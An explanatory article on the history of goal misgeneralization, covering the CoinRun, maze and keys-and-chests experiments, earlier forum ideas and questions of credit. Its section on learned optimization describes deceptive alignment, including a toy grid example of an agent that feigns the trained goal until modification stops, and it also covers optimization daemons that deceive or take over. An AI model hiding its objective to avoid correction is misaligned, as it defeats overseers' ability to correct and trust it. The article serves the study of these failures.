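# Goal misgeneralization: the 2022 papers, the forum writing behind them, and who was credited

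## What goal misgeneralization is and what credit for it covers

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of trained AI systems. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin. Researchers trained an AI player on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the player still cleared the obstacles and dodged the enemies, but it usually ran past the coin to the right end of the level.

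Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described the general pattern in which a system keeps its capabilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Their paper was one of two that established the term in 2022. It grew out of a project at the AI Safety Camp, a programme that brings people together to research AI safety. The other paper came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Both groups drew on ideas that people had been working out for years on internet forums, so no one person deserves all the credit for goal misgeneralization.

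### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

The CoinRun player learned by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A program, the agent, receives an observation (here, the picture on the screen), picks an action (run, jump) and sometimes receives a reward, which is only a number. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy, and in modern systems a neural network carries it out. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for a little less, then training adjusts the network to raise the average, over the training levels, of

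r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In CoinRun the reward comes from reaching the coin. That reward is the intended objective.

The network receives only numbers, though, with nothing to indicate that they reward reaching the coin. On the training levels, going for the coin and going to the right end always earn the same reward, so more training on those levels cannot distinguish the two policies. Getting to the right end is a proxy, a goal that matches the intended one in training but may not match it later. Which policy the network learns depends on which is easier to learn, and the academic team guessed that it learns to run right because that is such a simple pattern of actions. The agent's behavioral objective, meaning the reward it appears to pursue, then differs from the intended one, and the training score does not show the difference.

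An agent can learn a proxy even if it doesn't match the goal perfectly in training. If one training level in a thousand has the coin in an odd place, an agent that fails on that level loses almost no reward on average, so training for average reward may not correct the proxy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows theoretically that goal misgeneralization remains possible when training approximately maximizes expected reward, but not when it approximately minimizes worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent got and the best it could have got. In the paper's experiments in small grid worlds, training on randomized levels produced the failure. Existing regret-based methods resisted it better, but did not always find the policy the theory requires.

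The levels with the moved coin differ systematically from the training levels. Researchers call such a change distribution shift and describe the new levels as out-of-distribution. Most work on distribution shift has dealt with systems that get worse at what they do, which can also happen in CoinRun. In the slides for their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues gave the example of an agent whose skill no longer carries over when the contrast of the game image is changed. This is a capability generalization failure, in which the system loses its competence and does nothing useful. The reward may be just as low as in goal misgeneralization, since the agent misses the coin in both cases, so someone has to watch what the agent does to tell the two failures apart.

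One reason the difference matters, even when the score is equally bad, is that the usual remedy can backfire. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), considered an agent that plans ahead using two learned models, one of what its actions will lead to and one of how much reward each outcome brings. Improving the first model should help the agent make fewer mistakes. But if the second is systematically biased, the same improvement makes the agent better at reaching the wrong outcome. The argument is persuasive for agents built this way, but the CoinRun agent has no separate planning model, so in its case the argument is more an intuition than a proof.

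Goal misgeneralization can also be confused with specification gaming, in which a system exploits a poorly chosen reward. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) distinguish the two in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, the blog post that accompanied DeepMind's paper. A system that games its reward scores high while doing something its designers dislike, whereas the CoinRun agent scores low on the reward used to train it. AI safety researchers use "outer alignment" for whether the training objective matches what the designers want, and "inner alignment" for whether the goal the system learns matches the training objective.

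The academic team used the word "goal" in the sense of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we describe a system as having goals because doing so helps explain its behavior. The word need not imply that the agent has wishes or that a goal is written down somewhere in the network. This standard is fairly loose, and it leaves open exactly when a policy has one goal and not another.

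### Forums, preprints, workshops and proceedings

Much of the early discussion took place on LessWrong, a community blog and discussion site, and on the Alignment Forum, a sister site for research on AI alignment (roughly, getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend). Posts on the Alignment Forum also appear on LessWrong. Posts go up without peer review, and readers vote and comment on them. jbkjr and Langosco (2021) presented the CoinRun work this way in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, and the commenters included Rohin Shah, later the first author of DeepMind's 2022 paper. The forums are quick and open, and ideas get criticism early. But people can post under usernames, as jbkjr did, and an idea may pass through several posts and comment threads before anyone states it precisely, which makes it hard to say whose it was.

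arXiv is a free online archive where researchers post papers before formal publication, or instead of it. Moderators screen what comes in, but they do not referee it, and people call such a paper a preprint. What matters most for questions of credit is how the archive handles revisions. Each paper keeps one identifying number for good, while its successive versions carry the labels v1, v2 and so on, each with its own date, and the old versions generally stay available. So authors can change the title, the text and even the list of authors without starting a new record. The academic team did change its title: the paper of 2022 is a revision of a preprint from 2021 that called the phenomenon "objective robustness failure". A citation that gives the new title with the old year, or the reverse, can therefore mislead a reader about who had written what by when.

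In machine learning, unlike most sciences, the main publications are conference papers, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is one of the field's leading venues. ICML also hosts workshops, which are smaller meetings on a particular theme. Workshop organizers tend to review submissions more lightly, and authors can usually submit the same work to a full conference later. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco and Sharkey, is listed as a workshop paper on the ICML website for 2021. The main conference has referees review each submission, rejects most submissions, and publishes the rest in its proceedings. The academic team's paper was accepted in 2022 and is on pages 12004 to 12019 of that year's proceedings.

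Hiring committees generally give more weight to a proceedings paper than to a preprint, and much more to a preprint than to a forum post, if they count the post at all. Citation databases have a similar bias. This weighting doesn't show where an idea came from. Someone can post the important idea in a comment thread and barely appear in the academic record, while someone who writes it up properly two years later gets the citations and may also have done most of the hard work.

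### What there is to take credit for

"Who discovered goal misgeneralization?" is a bad question because it treats several contributions as one. One contribution was to point out that a system can fail by competently pursuing the wrong goal, and that this is a different problem from incompetence. This required no computer or data, and it is the hardest contribution to put a date on because people often express an idea vaguely before anyone states it well.

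To propose an experiment, someone has to describe an environment in which the intended goal and a proxy agree during training and diverge afterward, so that the agent's behavior shows which one it learned. The academic team based a maze experiment on an idea from Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who wrote about these questions on the forums, and a keys-and-chests experiment on a suggestion by Matthew Barnett. Neither man ran those experiments for the 2021 project.

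Running an experiment deserves separate credit from proposing it, and not just for the labour. A proposal includes a guess about what a neural network will learn, but the network may learn something else, so the failure is only a prediction until someone trains the agent and checks. In their abstract, Langosco and colleagues claimed priority specifically for the experimental work, which they called "the first explicit empirical demonstrations" of goal misgeneralization. A reader could accept that claim and still credit someone else with the idea. Finding an earlier demonstration would disprove the claim, but it wouldn't make the experiments any less good.

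A formal definition is a further contribution. It turns "the agent pursues the wrong goal" into conditions that a system either meets or doesn't, so people who disagree about an example can check it against them. Coining the name is a separate contribution, and may be made by someone other than the person who first noticed the problem. A name that catches on can do more for an idea than a good definition, because later writers need a term for the idea and tend to cite the paper where they found it.

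Another contribution was bringing the idea to people who had not heard of it. In 2021 the academic team said openly that this was a large part of its purpose. Many Alignment Forum readers already found the problem obvious, and the team hoped concrete examples would convince machine learning researchers elsewhere. DeepMind's blog post served a similar purpose for a still broader public. It seems unfair to dismiss this work as mere publicity, because an argument known to only a few hundred forum readers has little effect on how companies build AI systems.

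Academic papers record credit in the byline, the acknowledgements and the list of references, but these do not match the jobs above. There is no fixed rule on whether a person who suggested an experiment should be made an author, thanked or cited, so two fair-minded teams could treat the same suggestion differently.

### The order of events

The main dates run as follows.

| Date | What appeared | Channel |
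|---|---|---|
| 2016 onward | Discussion of trained systems whose learned goals differ from their training objective | Forums |
| 2019 | "Risks from Learned Optimization", by Hubinger and four co-authors, on inner alignment and on mesa-optimization (training that produces a model which itself runs an optimization process, with an objective of its own) | arXiv |
| 28 May 2021 | "Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning", the academic team's first preprint | arXiv |
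| 23 June 2021 | The post by jbkjr and Langosco on the same experiments | LessWrong and the Alignment Forum |
| 2021 | The entry by Langosco and Sharkey, under the preprint's title | ICML 2021 workshop |
| 17–23 July 2022 | The revised paper by Langosco and colleagues, now with "goal misgeneralization" in its title | ICML 2022 proceedings |
| 4 October 2022 | "Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals", the DeepMind paper | arXiv |
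| 7 October 2022 | The blog post by Shah and colleagues | DeepMind's website |
| 2 November 2022 | Second version of the DeepMind paper | arXiv |

The two 2022 papers can fairly be called concurrent, but that description is mostly wrong for the underlying work. About eleven weeks separate the opening of ICML 2022 from the first version of the DeepMind paper. The academic team's first preprint, however, came out 16 months before the DeepMind paper and already contained the central idea. The 2021 abstract by Langosco and Sharkey describes an agent that "retains its capabilities out-of-distribution yet pursues the wrong objective". The team's 2022 abstract has the same sentence with "goal" in place of "objective".

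The word "concurrent" accurately describes both the two groups' papers and their work on a formal definition. In 2021 the academic team wrote that formally defining what it means for an agent to have a goal was outside the project's scope, and both groups published their definitions in 2022. The word does not fit the experiments, because the result in which the CoinRun agent runs past its coin had already been public for more than a year.

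## The idea in forum writing and technical reports, 2016 to 2020

People described the central idea of goal misgeneralization years before the academic team trained its CoinRun agent. At first they mostly had very powerful future systems in mind, and it took about four years for their descriptions to clearly cover a video-game player as well.

The idea predates 2016. The LessWrong wiki entry *Optimization daemons* traces a similar idea to a message that Wei Dai sent to the SL4 mailing list in December 2003. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, had also called humans "optimized optimizers" in an essay now collected on Read the Sequences.

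### Daemons

Yudkowsky named the idea in *Optimization daemons*, a page on Arbital (a website for explaining mathematics and AI alignment) that probably dates from 2016. He started from natural selection, which favoured DNA that got itself copied and eventually produced brains that could plan. Selection kept the goals in those brains because they went along with reproduction at first. Then people began to share ideas, their abilities grew quickly, and what they pursued no longer tracked the copying of DNA. Yudkowsky called an optimizer that arises in this way a "daemon" of the process that produced it, so humans are daemons of natural selection.

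Yudkowsky worried that the same thing could happen inside an advanced AI. If the AI optimized one of its own components hard enough, the component might become a daemon and take over, pursuing something that had once correlated with, for example, the amount of available memory. He listed four conditions, any one of which would prevent this: the optimization is too weak, the component is too simple to contain a planner, the AI understands the problem well enough to avoid it, or the AI only builds subsystems that share its goals and safety properties. He thought current systems seemed to meet the first condition.

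This story already contains a proxy that correlates with the original target and later diverges from it. But the divergence happens because the daemon becomes far more capable, whereas in CoinRun someone only moved a coin. Yudkowsky also didn't compare a daemon with a system that fails through incompetence, which is half of the later concept.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, found a stranger place for daemons in "What does the universal prior actually look like?" (2016). The universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, is an idealized rule for predicting a sequence of data. Every possible computer program gets a weight that halves with each extra bit of length, and the probability of a sequence x is

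P(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Each new piece of data rules out the programs that predicted it wrongly. No real computer could do this, but theorists use it as a model of ideal prediction.

Christiano pointed out that some short programs simulate entire universes with simple laws of physics, and that intelligent beings might evolve in them. Those beings could work out that someone was using the universal prior to make important decisions. They could then make their universe output that person's data correctly for a long time, and falsify a prediction when it mattered. Christiano thought it plausible that such programs start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the total weight. That is a large share in this context, since a program only 30 bits longer than another starts with about a billionth of its weight.

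People still dispute this argument. One critic replied that the simulated beings could never observe which features of their world end up in the output, so they couldn't control it. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, defended the claim that they could influence the prior effectively. Wyeth (2025) had thought that if a sound predictor takes the simulation seriously, we should too, and so nothing should be called an attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, he partly came to agree with Christiano. A predictor chosen only for its record on past data may owe that record to something that later stops holding. This is the point that matters for goal misgeneralization, and it doesn't depend on the simulated beings. Christiano's predictor does go wrong on purpose, however, while the CoinRun agent isn't deceiving anyone.

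### Subsystems and the reward-result gap

In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (2017), Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, asked whether an ideal agent would have daemons among its own subsystems. She imagined an agent that has to design a rocket to Neptune and can either think about rockets itself or simulate an alien civilization and ask it. The aliens might supply a rocket that works but carries robots that serve the aliens' aims. In her toy model, a design works if its hash (a scrambled code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse) begins with 100 zeros. The agent can check a design but can't find one that works, while the aliens already know some. They send a treacherous one, and the agent checks the zeros and builds it. The trick depends on the aliens knowing something the agent doesn't, but an ideal agent could read off whatever the simulated aliens know and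 then ignore their advice.

Twelve days later Taylor partly took this back. In *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system*, she argued that a real agent that was as efficient as possible would have some daemons and would use part of its resources to control them. These resources could add up. For example, if the world, every nation, every city and so on down to the parts of a cell each spent 10% more on security, and the increases compounded over seven levels, total spending would nearly double. One commenter doubted that well-built minds develop sophisticated daemons at all, since the brain's visual system never seems to attempt a takeover.

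Taylor credited others carefully, as forum writers often do. She described the earlier post as mostly a restatement of comments by Christiano, and said that the later one came out of conversations with "Scott, Critch, Ryan, and Tsvi" and separately with Paul. Regular readers would recognize these people, but credit given this way would not appear in a citation database. Christiano then returned to the subject in *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?*. He suggested that the smallest circuit that solves a problem might contain no daemon, because a daemon has to reason about whether to predict well, and a circuit could be smaller if it left out that reasoning and just predicted well.

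Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant described the same worry more generally in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties of reasoning about agents that are part of the world they act in. They noted that such agents consist of parts that "can work at cross purposes". Their worry is still about a part of an agent turning against the rest, whereas in goal misgeneralization the whole agent has the wrong goal.

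Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, came closer to everyday machine learning. They proposed that a user gives feedback, a reward model learns from the feedback what the user wants, and an agent trains on the rewards this model hands out. One advantage they saw was that researchers could examine the alignment of the reward model and the alignment of the agent's policy separately. They used the term "reward-result gap" for the difference between the reward model and the reward that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the agent. (Inverse reinforcement learning works backward, from behavior to a reward that would explain it.)

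The reward-result gap is a mismatch between the training reward and what the agent does, and it can occur without a daemon or takeover. The concept is very general and does not specify what causes the mismatch. David Krueger, who worked on the paper as an intern at DeepMind, later co-wrote the academic team's ICML 2022 paper.

### Risks from Learned Optimization

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues published *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* in 2019 as a preprint and a sequence of forum posts. They turned these scattered arguments into a theory with its own vocabulary. They defined an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it does no searching, whereas the person who designed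 it was one.

A training algorithm is also an optimizer, since it searches through settings of a neural network. Hubinger and colleagues called it the base optimizer, and its standard the base objective. If training produces a network that itself runs a search, the network is a mesa-optimizer, and the standard it searches by is its mesa-objective. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".) They summarized the relation as

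θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

Here θ is the network's parameters and π_θ is the policy that results from them. The network selects the policy that scores best on its mesa-objective, O_mesa, while training selects the parameters whose policy scores best on the base objective, O_base. Training therefore never compares the two objectives directly, and any mesa-objective is sufficient if it leads to a policy that scores well on the training data.

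"Risks from Learned Optimization" introduced the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment". It used "inner alignment" only for the match between the base objective and a mesa-objective, so the term applied only to networks that perform search. Many people now use it more broadly, and researchers later argued over the difference.

A mesa-optimizer is pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not on all the data it may meet later. Hubinger and colleagues gave the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, which in training is equivalent to giving 1 for reaching something red. In mazes with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the agent might go to the doors, or just as reliably to the red objects. In the second case, they wrote, "its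 capabilities might generalize while its objective does not." By adding in a footnote that the agent might also fail to generalize at all, they distinguished goal misgeneralization from capability generalization failure three years before the ICML paper.

They also described several ways in which pseudo-alignment can come about. In two of their examples, the robot's objective is a proxy for cleaning. A robot whose objective is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible will clean well until it gets the chance to scatter the dust and sweep it again. Another, whose objective is to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner, might find that the soil in a potted plant is a better source. A third robot's objective is for as little stuff as possible to exist, and it cleans because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It would stop once it learned otherwise, even if nothing in the room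 had changed.

Hubinger and colleagues took the analogy with evolution from the earlier writing on daemons. Evolution is the base optimizer, genetic fitness is the base objective, and human brains are mesa-optimizers that pursue food, company and much else. Someone who decides not to have children may be pursuing their own goals competently while doing badly on genetic fitness. Hubinger and colleagues admitted in a footnote that they "do not expect our analogy to live up to intense scrutiny", and offered it as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that an optimizer can produce another optimizer with different goals.

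Writers who used the analogy with evolution noted that evolution shapes a brain only indirectly, through DNA, while training adjusts each parameter of a network. Early humans also had no way of finding out that genes existed, so they could hardly have aimed to spread them, but an AI system may well have access to information about its training objective. The analogy shows that a selection process can produce a competent system with a different goal, but it is little evidence of how often machine learning will do so.

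### Why training would favour a proxy

Hubinger and colleagues supported the more general claim, that proxies are likely, with arguments about training itself. The most basic is that training data often fit many objectives equally well, and most of these are wrong. Sometimes the data contain enough information to identify the right objective, but training can't use it. Suppose that pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, that nothing else turns it on, and that the reward depends on the lamp. An agent that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight behave identically. The delay of the reward shows that it comes from the lamp, but training can't use this to favor one agent over the other, because it selects agents by their behavior.

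A proxy can also save computation. An agent that cared only about the base objective would have to work out what that objective required each time it ran. A child whose only aim was to spread its genes would have to reason that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much more computation than disliking pain. Proxies can also be simpler, and training tends to produce simple solutions. Since many more wrong objectives than right ones fit the training data, some of the wrong ones will probably be simpler than any right one.

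The order of learning may also matter. To pursue a proxy, an agent has to model how its actions affect the proxy. To pursue the base objective, it may also have to model how the proxy affects the base objective, which is useless until it can model how its actions affect the proxy. So the authors expected agents to become competent at pursuing proxies first and perhaps better aligned later. They acknowledged that this argument was informal, and it assumes that the agent's computation divides neatly into such parts.

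One remedy they considered was to search for training situations that reveal when a network has learned the wrong objective. If a network finds shorter objectives more easily, and the base objective takes n bits to write down, the search has to rule out up to about 2ⁿ shorter ones. That number doubles with each extra bit, so the remedy becomes very hard, though not impossible, for a complicated objective.

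More varied training should help to rule out proxies, but it also makes mesa-optimizers more likely in the first place. Hubinger and colleagues showed this with a toy model. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy, and that training has P bits of optimization to spend. It can spend f(x) of them on building a network that does x bits of searching for itself, and divide the rest among the situations. The total available in each situation is then

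(P − f(x))/N + x.

Another bit of internal search is worth adding as long as it takes fewer than N bits from training, so a larger N favours search. The authors said the model makes many questionable simplifying assumptions, and it is best read as a sketch of why variety would favour planning over a long list of fixed habits.

They saw two dangers in an optimizer with the wrong objective. It might take extreme actions that its programmers never had in mind, or it might learn to hide its objective, which they called deceptive alignment. In their example, training rewards an agent for reaching corner A of a small grid, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over five rounds. Training can change the agent only in the first two rounds. An agent that goes to B at once is corrected and reaches B only once, while an agent that goes to A twice and then to B reaches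 B three times. This deception requires an agent that cares about later rounds, knows what training is selecting for and expects the threat of modification to end. Goal misgeneralization doesn't require these conditions, because an agent can pursue the wrong goal without knowing that it is in training.

The paper offers theoretical arguments and no concrete demonstrations, because its authors expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. Producing it in existing systems would probably have required an artificial setup, and it would have been hard to tell whether they had succeeded without a precise definition of "optimizer" or good tools for looking inside networks. They described their work as "still only speculative".

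In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger and colleagues claimed the word "mesa-optimization" as their own coinage but credited an earlier writer with proposing "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". They cited the "optimization daemons" framework but hoped to replace it, partly because the term made networks sound too much like people. LessWrong's later wiki entry, *Mesa optimization*, also gives "Inner Optimizer" and "Optimization Daemons" as earlier names for the concept. Hubinger and colleagues defined an agent's behavioral objective as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover, an idea they credited to Leike and colleagues. They thanked Christiano for a distinction they used in analysing deception, and a longer list of people, including Jan Leike, Stuart Armstrong and Rohin Shah, for feedback.

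Vladimir Mikulik, a co-author of the 2019 paper, also took part in the earlier discussion. LessWrong's *Malign prior arguments*, a list of posts on the universal prior, includes one he wrote in July 2018, almost a year before the paper appeared. The paper doesn't attribute particular ideas to any of its five authors, and according to the forum version, Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Mikulik and Joar Skalse contributed equally, so there is no good reason to credit the theory to Hubinger alone because his name comes first.

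### Capability and objective on separate axes

Mikulik published "2-D Robustness" on the Alignment Forum in August 2019. He described it as a framing that he, Hubinger, van Merwijk and Skalse had developed while writing the larger report but had not included in it. He suggested treating robustness as two quantities, one for whether a system's capabilities carry over to new situations and one for whether its objective does. Researchers usually treat it as a single quantity, how well a system keeps scoring in new situations.

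The red-door agent can show all four combinations. Suppose the new mazes are larger than the training mazes and have blue doors and red objects.

| | The objective carries over | The objective does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities carry over** | The agent finds its way to the blue door | The agent finds its way to a red object |
| **Capabilities do not carry over** | The agent tries for the blue door and gets stuck | The agent tries for a red object and gets stuck |

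Only the agent that reaches the blue door gets the reward. But if the red objects were emergency switches, the agent that could reach them would be more worrying. Mikulik concluded that more robustness isn't always better, because an agent with the wrong objective may be safer if it gets confused than if it stays competent. He conceded that he had no obvious way to measure the two axes.

The difficulty is theoretical as well as practical. In "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents", Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had proved in 2018 that behavior doesn't split uniquely into a reward and a planner (the procedure that turns a reward into actions). The agent that gets stuck in a dead end may want the door and plan badly. But its behavior would be the same if it planned flawlessly and got its reward from standing in dead ends, if it wanted nothing and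 moved by fixed habit, or if it hated dead ends and always picked the worst action available. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle which is right, because some of the absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one.

In the comments under Mikulik's post, in 2021 or later, one reader questioned why two axes would be better than one if a policy doesn't divide into a planner and a reward. Another commenter replied that the theorem only rules out dividing it using behavior alone, without further assumptions, and that we usually know more than that. He said people can often tell incompetence from bad intentions, and researchers can retrain a model a little, or prompt it differently, to see whether it already had the missing ability. His example was robots that plan by searching for a good path. In new surroundings they often do badly by the reward their programmers wrote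 because the search is too hard, and he thought it would be perverse to say that they wanted something else. He also thought the distinction was worth keeping because capability failures may go away as systems grow, while failures of the objective may get worse.

The reply is convincing for clear cases. An agent that clears every obstacle and then runs past the coin isn't failing because it lacks skill. When an agent just gets stuck, the two axes alone aren't enough to decide, and the answer depends on what else the researcher knows or is willing to assume. The commenters disagreed about a standard case, an image classifier that misidentifies a slightly altered picture of a panda.

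### Objective robustness

Hubinger named and defined the two axes in "Clarifying inner alignment terminology", a forum post of November 2020. An agent has capability robustness if it performs well on its behavioral objective even out of distribution. It has objective robustness if the best possible policy for its behavioral objective would do nothing bad by the standard of the base objective it was trained on. He kept "inner alignment" for mesa-optimizers and treated it as one way to get objective robustness.

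Objective robustness is defined by behavior, which was the important change for the experiments that followed. Researchers could show that a network lacked it just by watching what the network did, so a simple game-playing network could now count as an example, whether or not it planned. Showing a lack of inner alignment, in the 2019 sense, required first showing that the network searched for plans using an objective of its own, and nobody knew how to do that.

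However, the definitions only work if people already agree on which actions count as mistakes, a weakness that comes from Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Hubinger still took the behavioral objective to be whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. If someone recovers it from everything the agent does, including its mistakes, then the agent in the dead end performs perfectly on its behavioral objective and has no capability failure.

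By the end of 2020, forum writers had distinguished losing a skill from using it for the wrong goal, and had argued at length that the wrong goal is more dangerous. They called the problem a failure of objective robustness, and the term "goal misgeneralization" came later. Some of them had proposed environments in which to look for it, but none of these works contained a trained agent that failed in this way.

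## From forum proposals to the CoinRun, maze and keys experiments

Forum writers designed two of the experiments in autumn 2019, and the academic team published results from them about twenty months later. The team also designed and ran the CoinRun experiment with the moved coin.

Hubinger (2019), in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, had listed five experiments he thought people might be able to run right away. He wrote the list, which he called "mostly just a brain dump", as part of his research at OpenAI, where Paul Christiano was a mentor. One idea was to train an agent where several simple objectives explain the reward equally well, then test it where those objectives lead to different behavior. Another was to show the agent its own reward during training and a false reward during testing, to find out whether it had learned a fixed goal or just followed the number it saw. Anyone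 could use an idea without asking him, but he requested in a footnote that they say where they got it and tell him what they found.

### What Hubinger and Barnett proposed

Hubinger developed the idea of competing objectives into a full proposal in "Towards an empirical investigation of inner alignment", posted on 23 September 2019. The academic team's papers cite it as a post from 2020. In his example, an agent learns to get to the end of small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the end. It is then put in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. The agent might get lost, because it only learned to solve small mazes. It might go to the end, as intended. Or it might find its way skilfully to the arrow, which is the failure Hubinger wanted to produce. One reader liked the example because, on first seeing the large maze, they couldn't tell whether the goal was supposed to be the end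 or the arrow.

Hubinger wanted to test his guess that agents favour simple, easily pursued proxies, but he worried about making the test trivial. If researchers build an environment in which two rewards always agree, they shouldn't be surprised when the agent learns the wrong one. He preferred a more natural environment, perhaps a physics simulation, with many proxies but few enough that researchers could work out which one the agent had learned. He also believed that the network would have to do some internal search to have an objective at all, and that researchers might need to change its architecture to make this possible.

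He expected some kinds of proxy to appear sooner than others. He compared the cleaning robot that sweeps as often as possible with one that cleans the room in order to fill its dustpan. He thought the second would be harder to produce with existing networks because it has to plan ahead. A commenter replied that he had reversed cause and effect, since putting dirt in the dustpan is what makes the room clean. The commenter thought a simpler failure was most likely. If an agent has to do X in order to do Y, and only Y earns a reward, it may learn to value both. If X later becomes much easier, the agent may do X and forget about Y.

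Hubinger mentioned in a footnote that Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, had recently written a similar proposal. Shah replied that he didn't plan to work on it soon and invited others to do so. He disagreed that the agent had to search internally. He thought it could instead learn rules of thumb that carry over well, and that an observer could still describe it as having a goal. He also wanted a much more realistic environment, such as Minecraft, to convince machine learning researchers. He doubted that existing networks would learn general skills in a simple environment. If the tester only moved the arrow, he expected the agent to keep its skill, but if the maze also got larger, he thought the agent would more likely than not fail completely.

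A few days after Hubinger's post, Matthew Barnett described the kind of environment the commenter had in mind, in "A simple environment for showing mesa misalignment". An agent moves around a maze containing keys and chests, and picks up any key it touches. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, it opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there are far more chests than keys, so an agent that looks for keys will keep running into chests on the way. In the test there are far more keys than chests. Barnett predicted that the agent would keep collecting keys and get no reward. He compared this to people's craving for calories, which were scarce when the craving evolved and no longer are.

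Barnett also suggested testing the agent in a much larger maze, to show that it was competent, and comparing it with two hand-written programs, one that collects keys as well as possible and one that opens chests as well as possible. If the agent behaved more like the key collector, that would be good evidence that it had learned the proxy.

Some commenters doubted that the proposed experiment would work as described. One thought that an agent able to see the whole maze would easily learn the right policy of going to the nearest key and then the nearest chest. This commenter recommended giving the agent a memory and showing it only the five-by-five area around itself. Another said that hoarding keys might not prove mesa-optimization, because the agent's policy could be too simple to count as search. Someone else asked why that mattered, when the danger comes from capabilities that carry over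 while the objective doesn't. The academic team later took this last view in its experiments and did not try to show that the agents were searching.

### How the team trained its agents

The team that met through the AI Safety Camp implemented both designs in 2021 and added the CoinRun experiment, which the contributions statement in the ICML 2022 paper credits to Lee Sharkey. The team built all of them from Procgen, a set of simple video games whose levels a program generates. Training on many levels matters because an agent that trains on only a few can memorize sequences of moves. It would then fail in a new level through incompetence, which would reveal nothing about its goal. Each agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

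The agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method for reinforcement learning. The network has two outputs. One, the actor, gives a probability for each action. The other, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come. After a batch of play, the algorithm works out the advantage A of each action, which is roughly how much better things went than the critic had estimated. It then adjusts the actor to raise the average of

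min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A).

Here ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and "clip" replaces any value outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer endpoint. Training makes actions more likely if they turned out well and less likely if they turned out badly, but clipping removes any benefit from changing a probability by more than about 20% in one round, which keeps training stable. The critic is used only during training, and the actor alone chooses the moves when the agent plays.

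The network was an ordinary one. It had no search procedure built in, and it had no memory either, so it chose each move from the current picture alone. The worries of 2019 about special architectures therefore turned out to be unnecessary for producing the failure. The team could find this out only by training the agents. (The result doesn't settle whether these networks search internally, because a simple habit of running right would produce the same behavior.)

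### The coin

The only way to earn points in CoinRun is to reach the coin, which gives 10 points and ends the level. The game normally puts the coin at the right end, so the team left the training levels unchanged and moved the coin only in the test, to a random place the character could reach. The agent sometimes ran into the coin on its way to the end.

Hubinger's worry about triviality applies less to this experiment than to his own maze, because the proxy was already present in a game that other researchers had made for studying generalization. jbkjr and Langosco also ran the levels with the moved coin on a CoinRun agent that another group had trained and published for a different purpose. It behaved the same way, so the failure had gone unnoticed in an existing agent.

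The team then tested how much variety in training would prevent this failure by training a series of agents with the coin placed at random in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the training levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, greatly improved the agent's behavior, and higher percentages improved it further. A forum commenter, adamShimi, read the 2021 graph as showing that 2% cut the failures to a third.

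The commenter also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of randomly placed coins rose. According to adamShimi, a few random coins may be enough to teach the agent that running right isn't the whole task, but not enough to make it good at the harder task. In the ICML 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues counted deaths and stuck agents on training levels, where the coin is usually at the end, and goal misgeneralization on test levels. The two rates therefore can't simply be added together.

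For the ICML version, the team also estimated how often an agent would touch the coin by luck. They made the coin invisible and recorded how often the agent still passed through its location. Even the agent that had never seen a moved coin in training missed visible coins slightly less often than expected for an agent that ignored them. So it may have responded to the coin a little, although its main habit was clearly to go to the end of the level.

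In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the CoinRun experiment with different methods. They trained ten agents from different random starting points, using the V-MPO algorithm, and tested each on 1,000 episodes. They also varied the coin's position within a stretch at the right end of every level, whereas the original experiment had moved it in only a few levels.

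| | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm | PPO | V-MPO |
| Memory in the network | No | Yes |
| Training levels | 100,000 | About 100 million |
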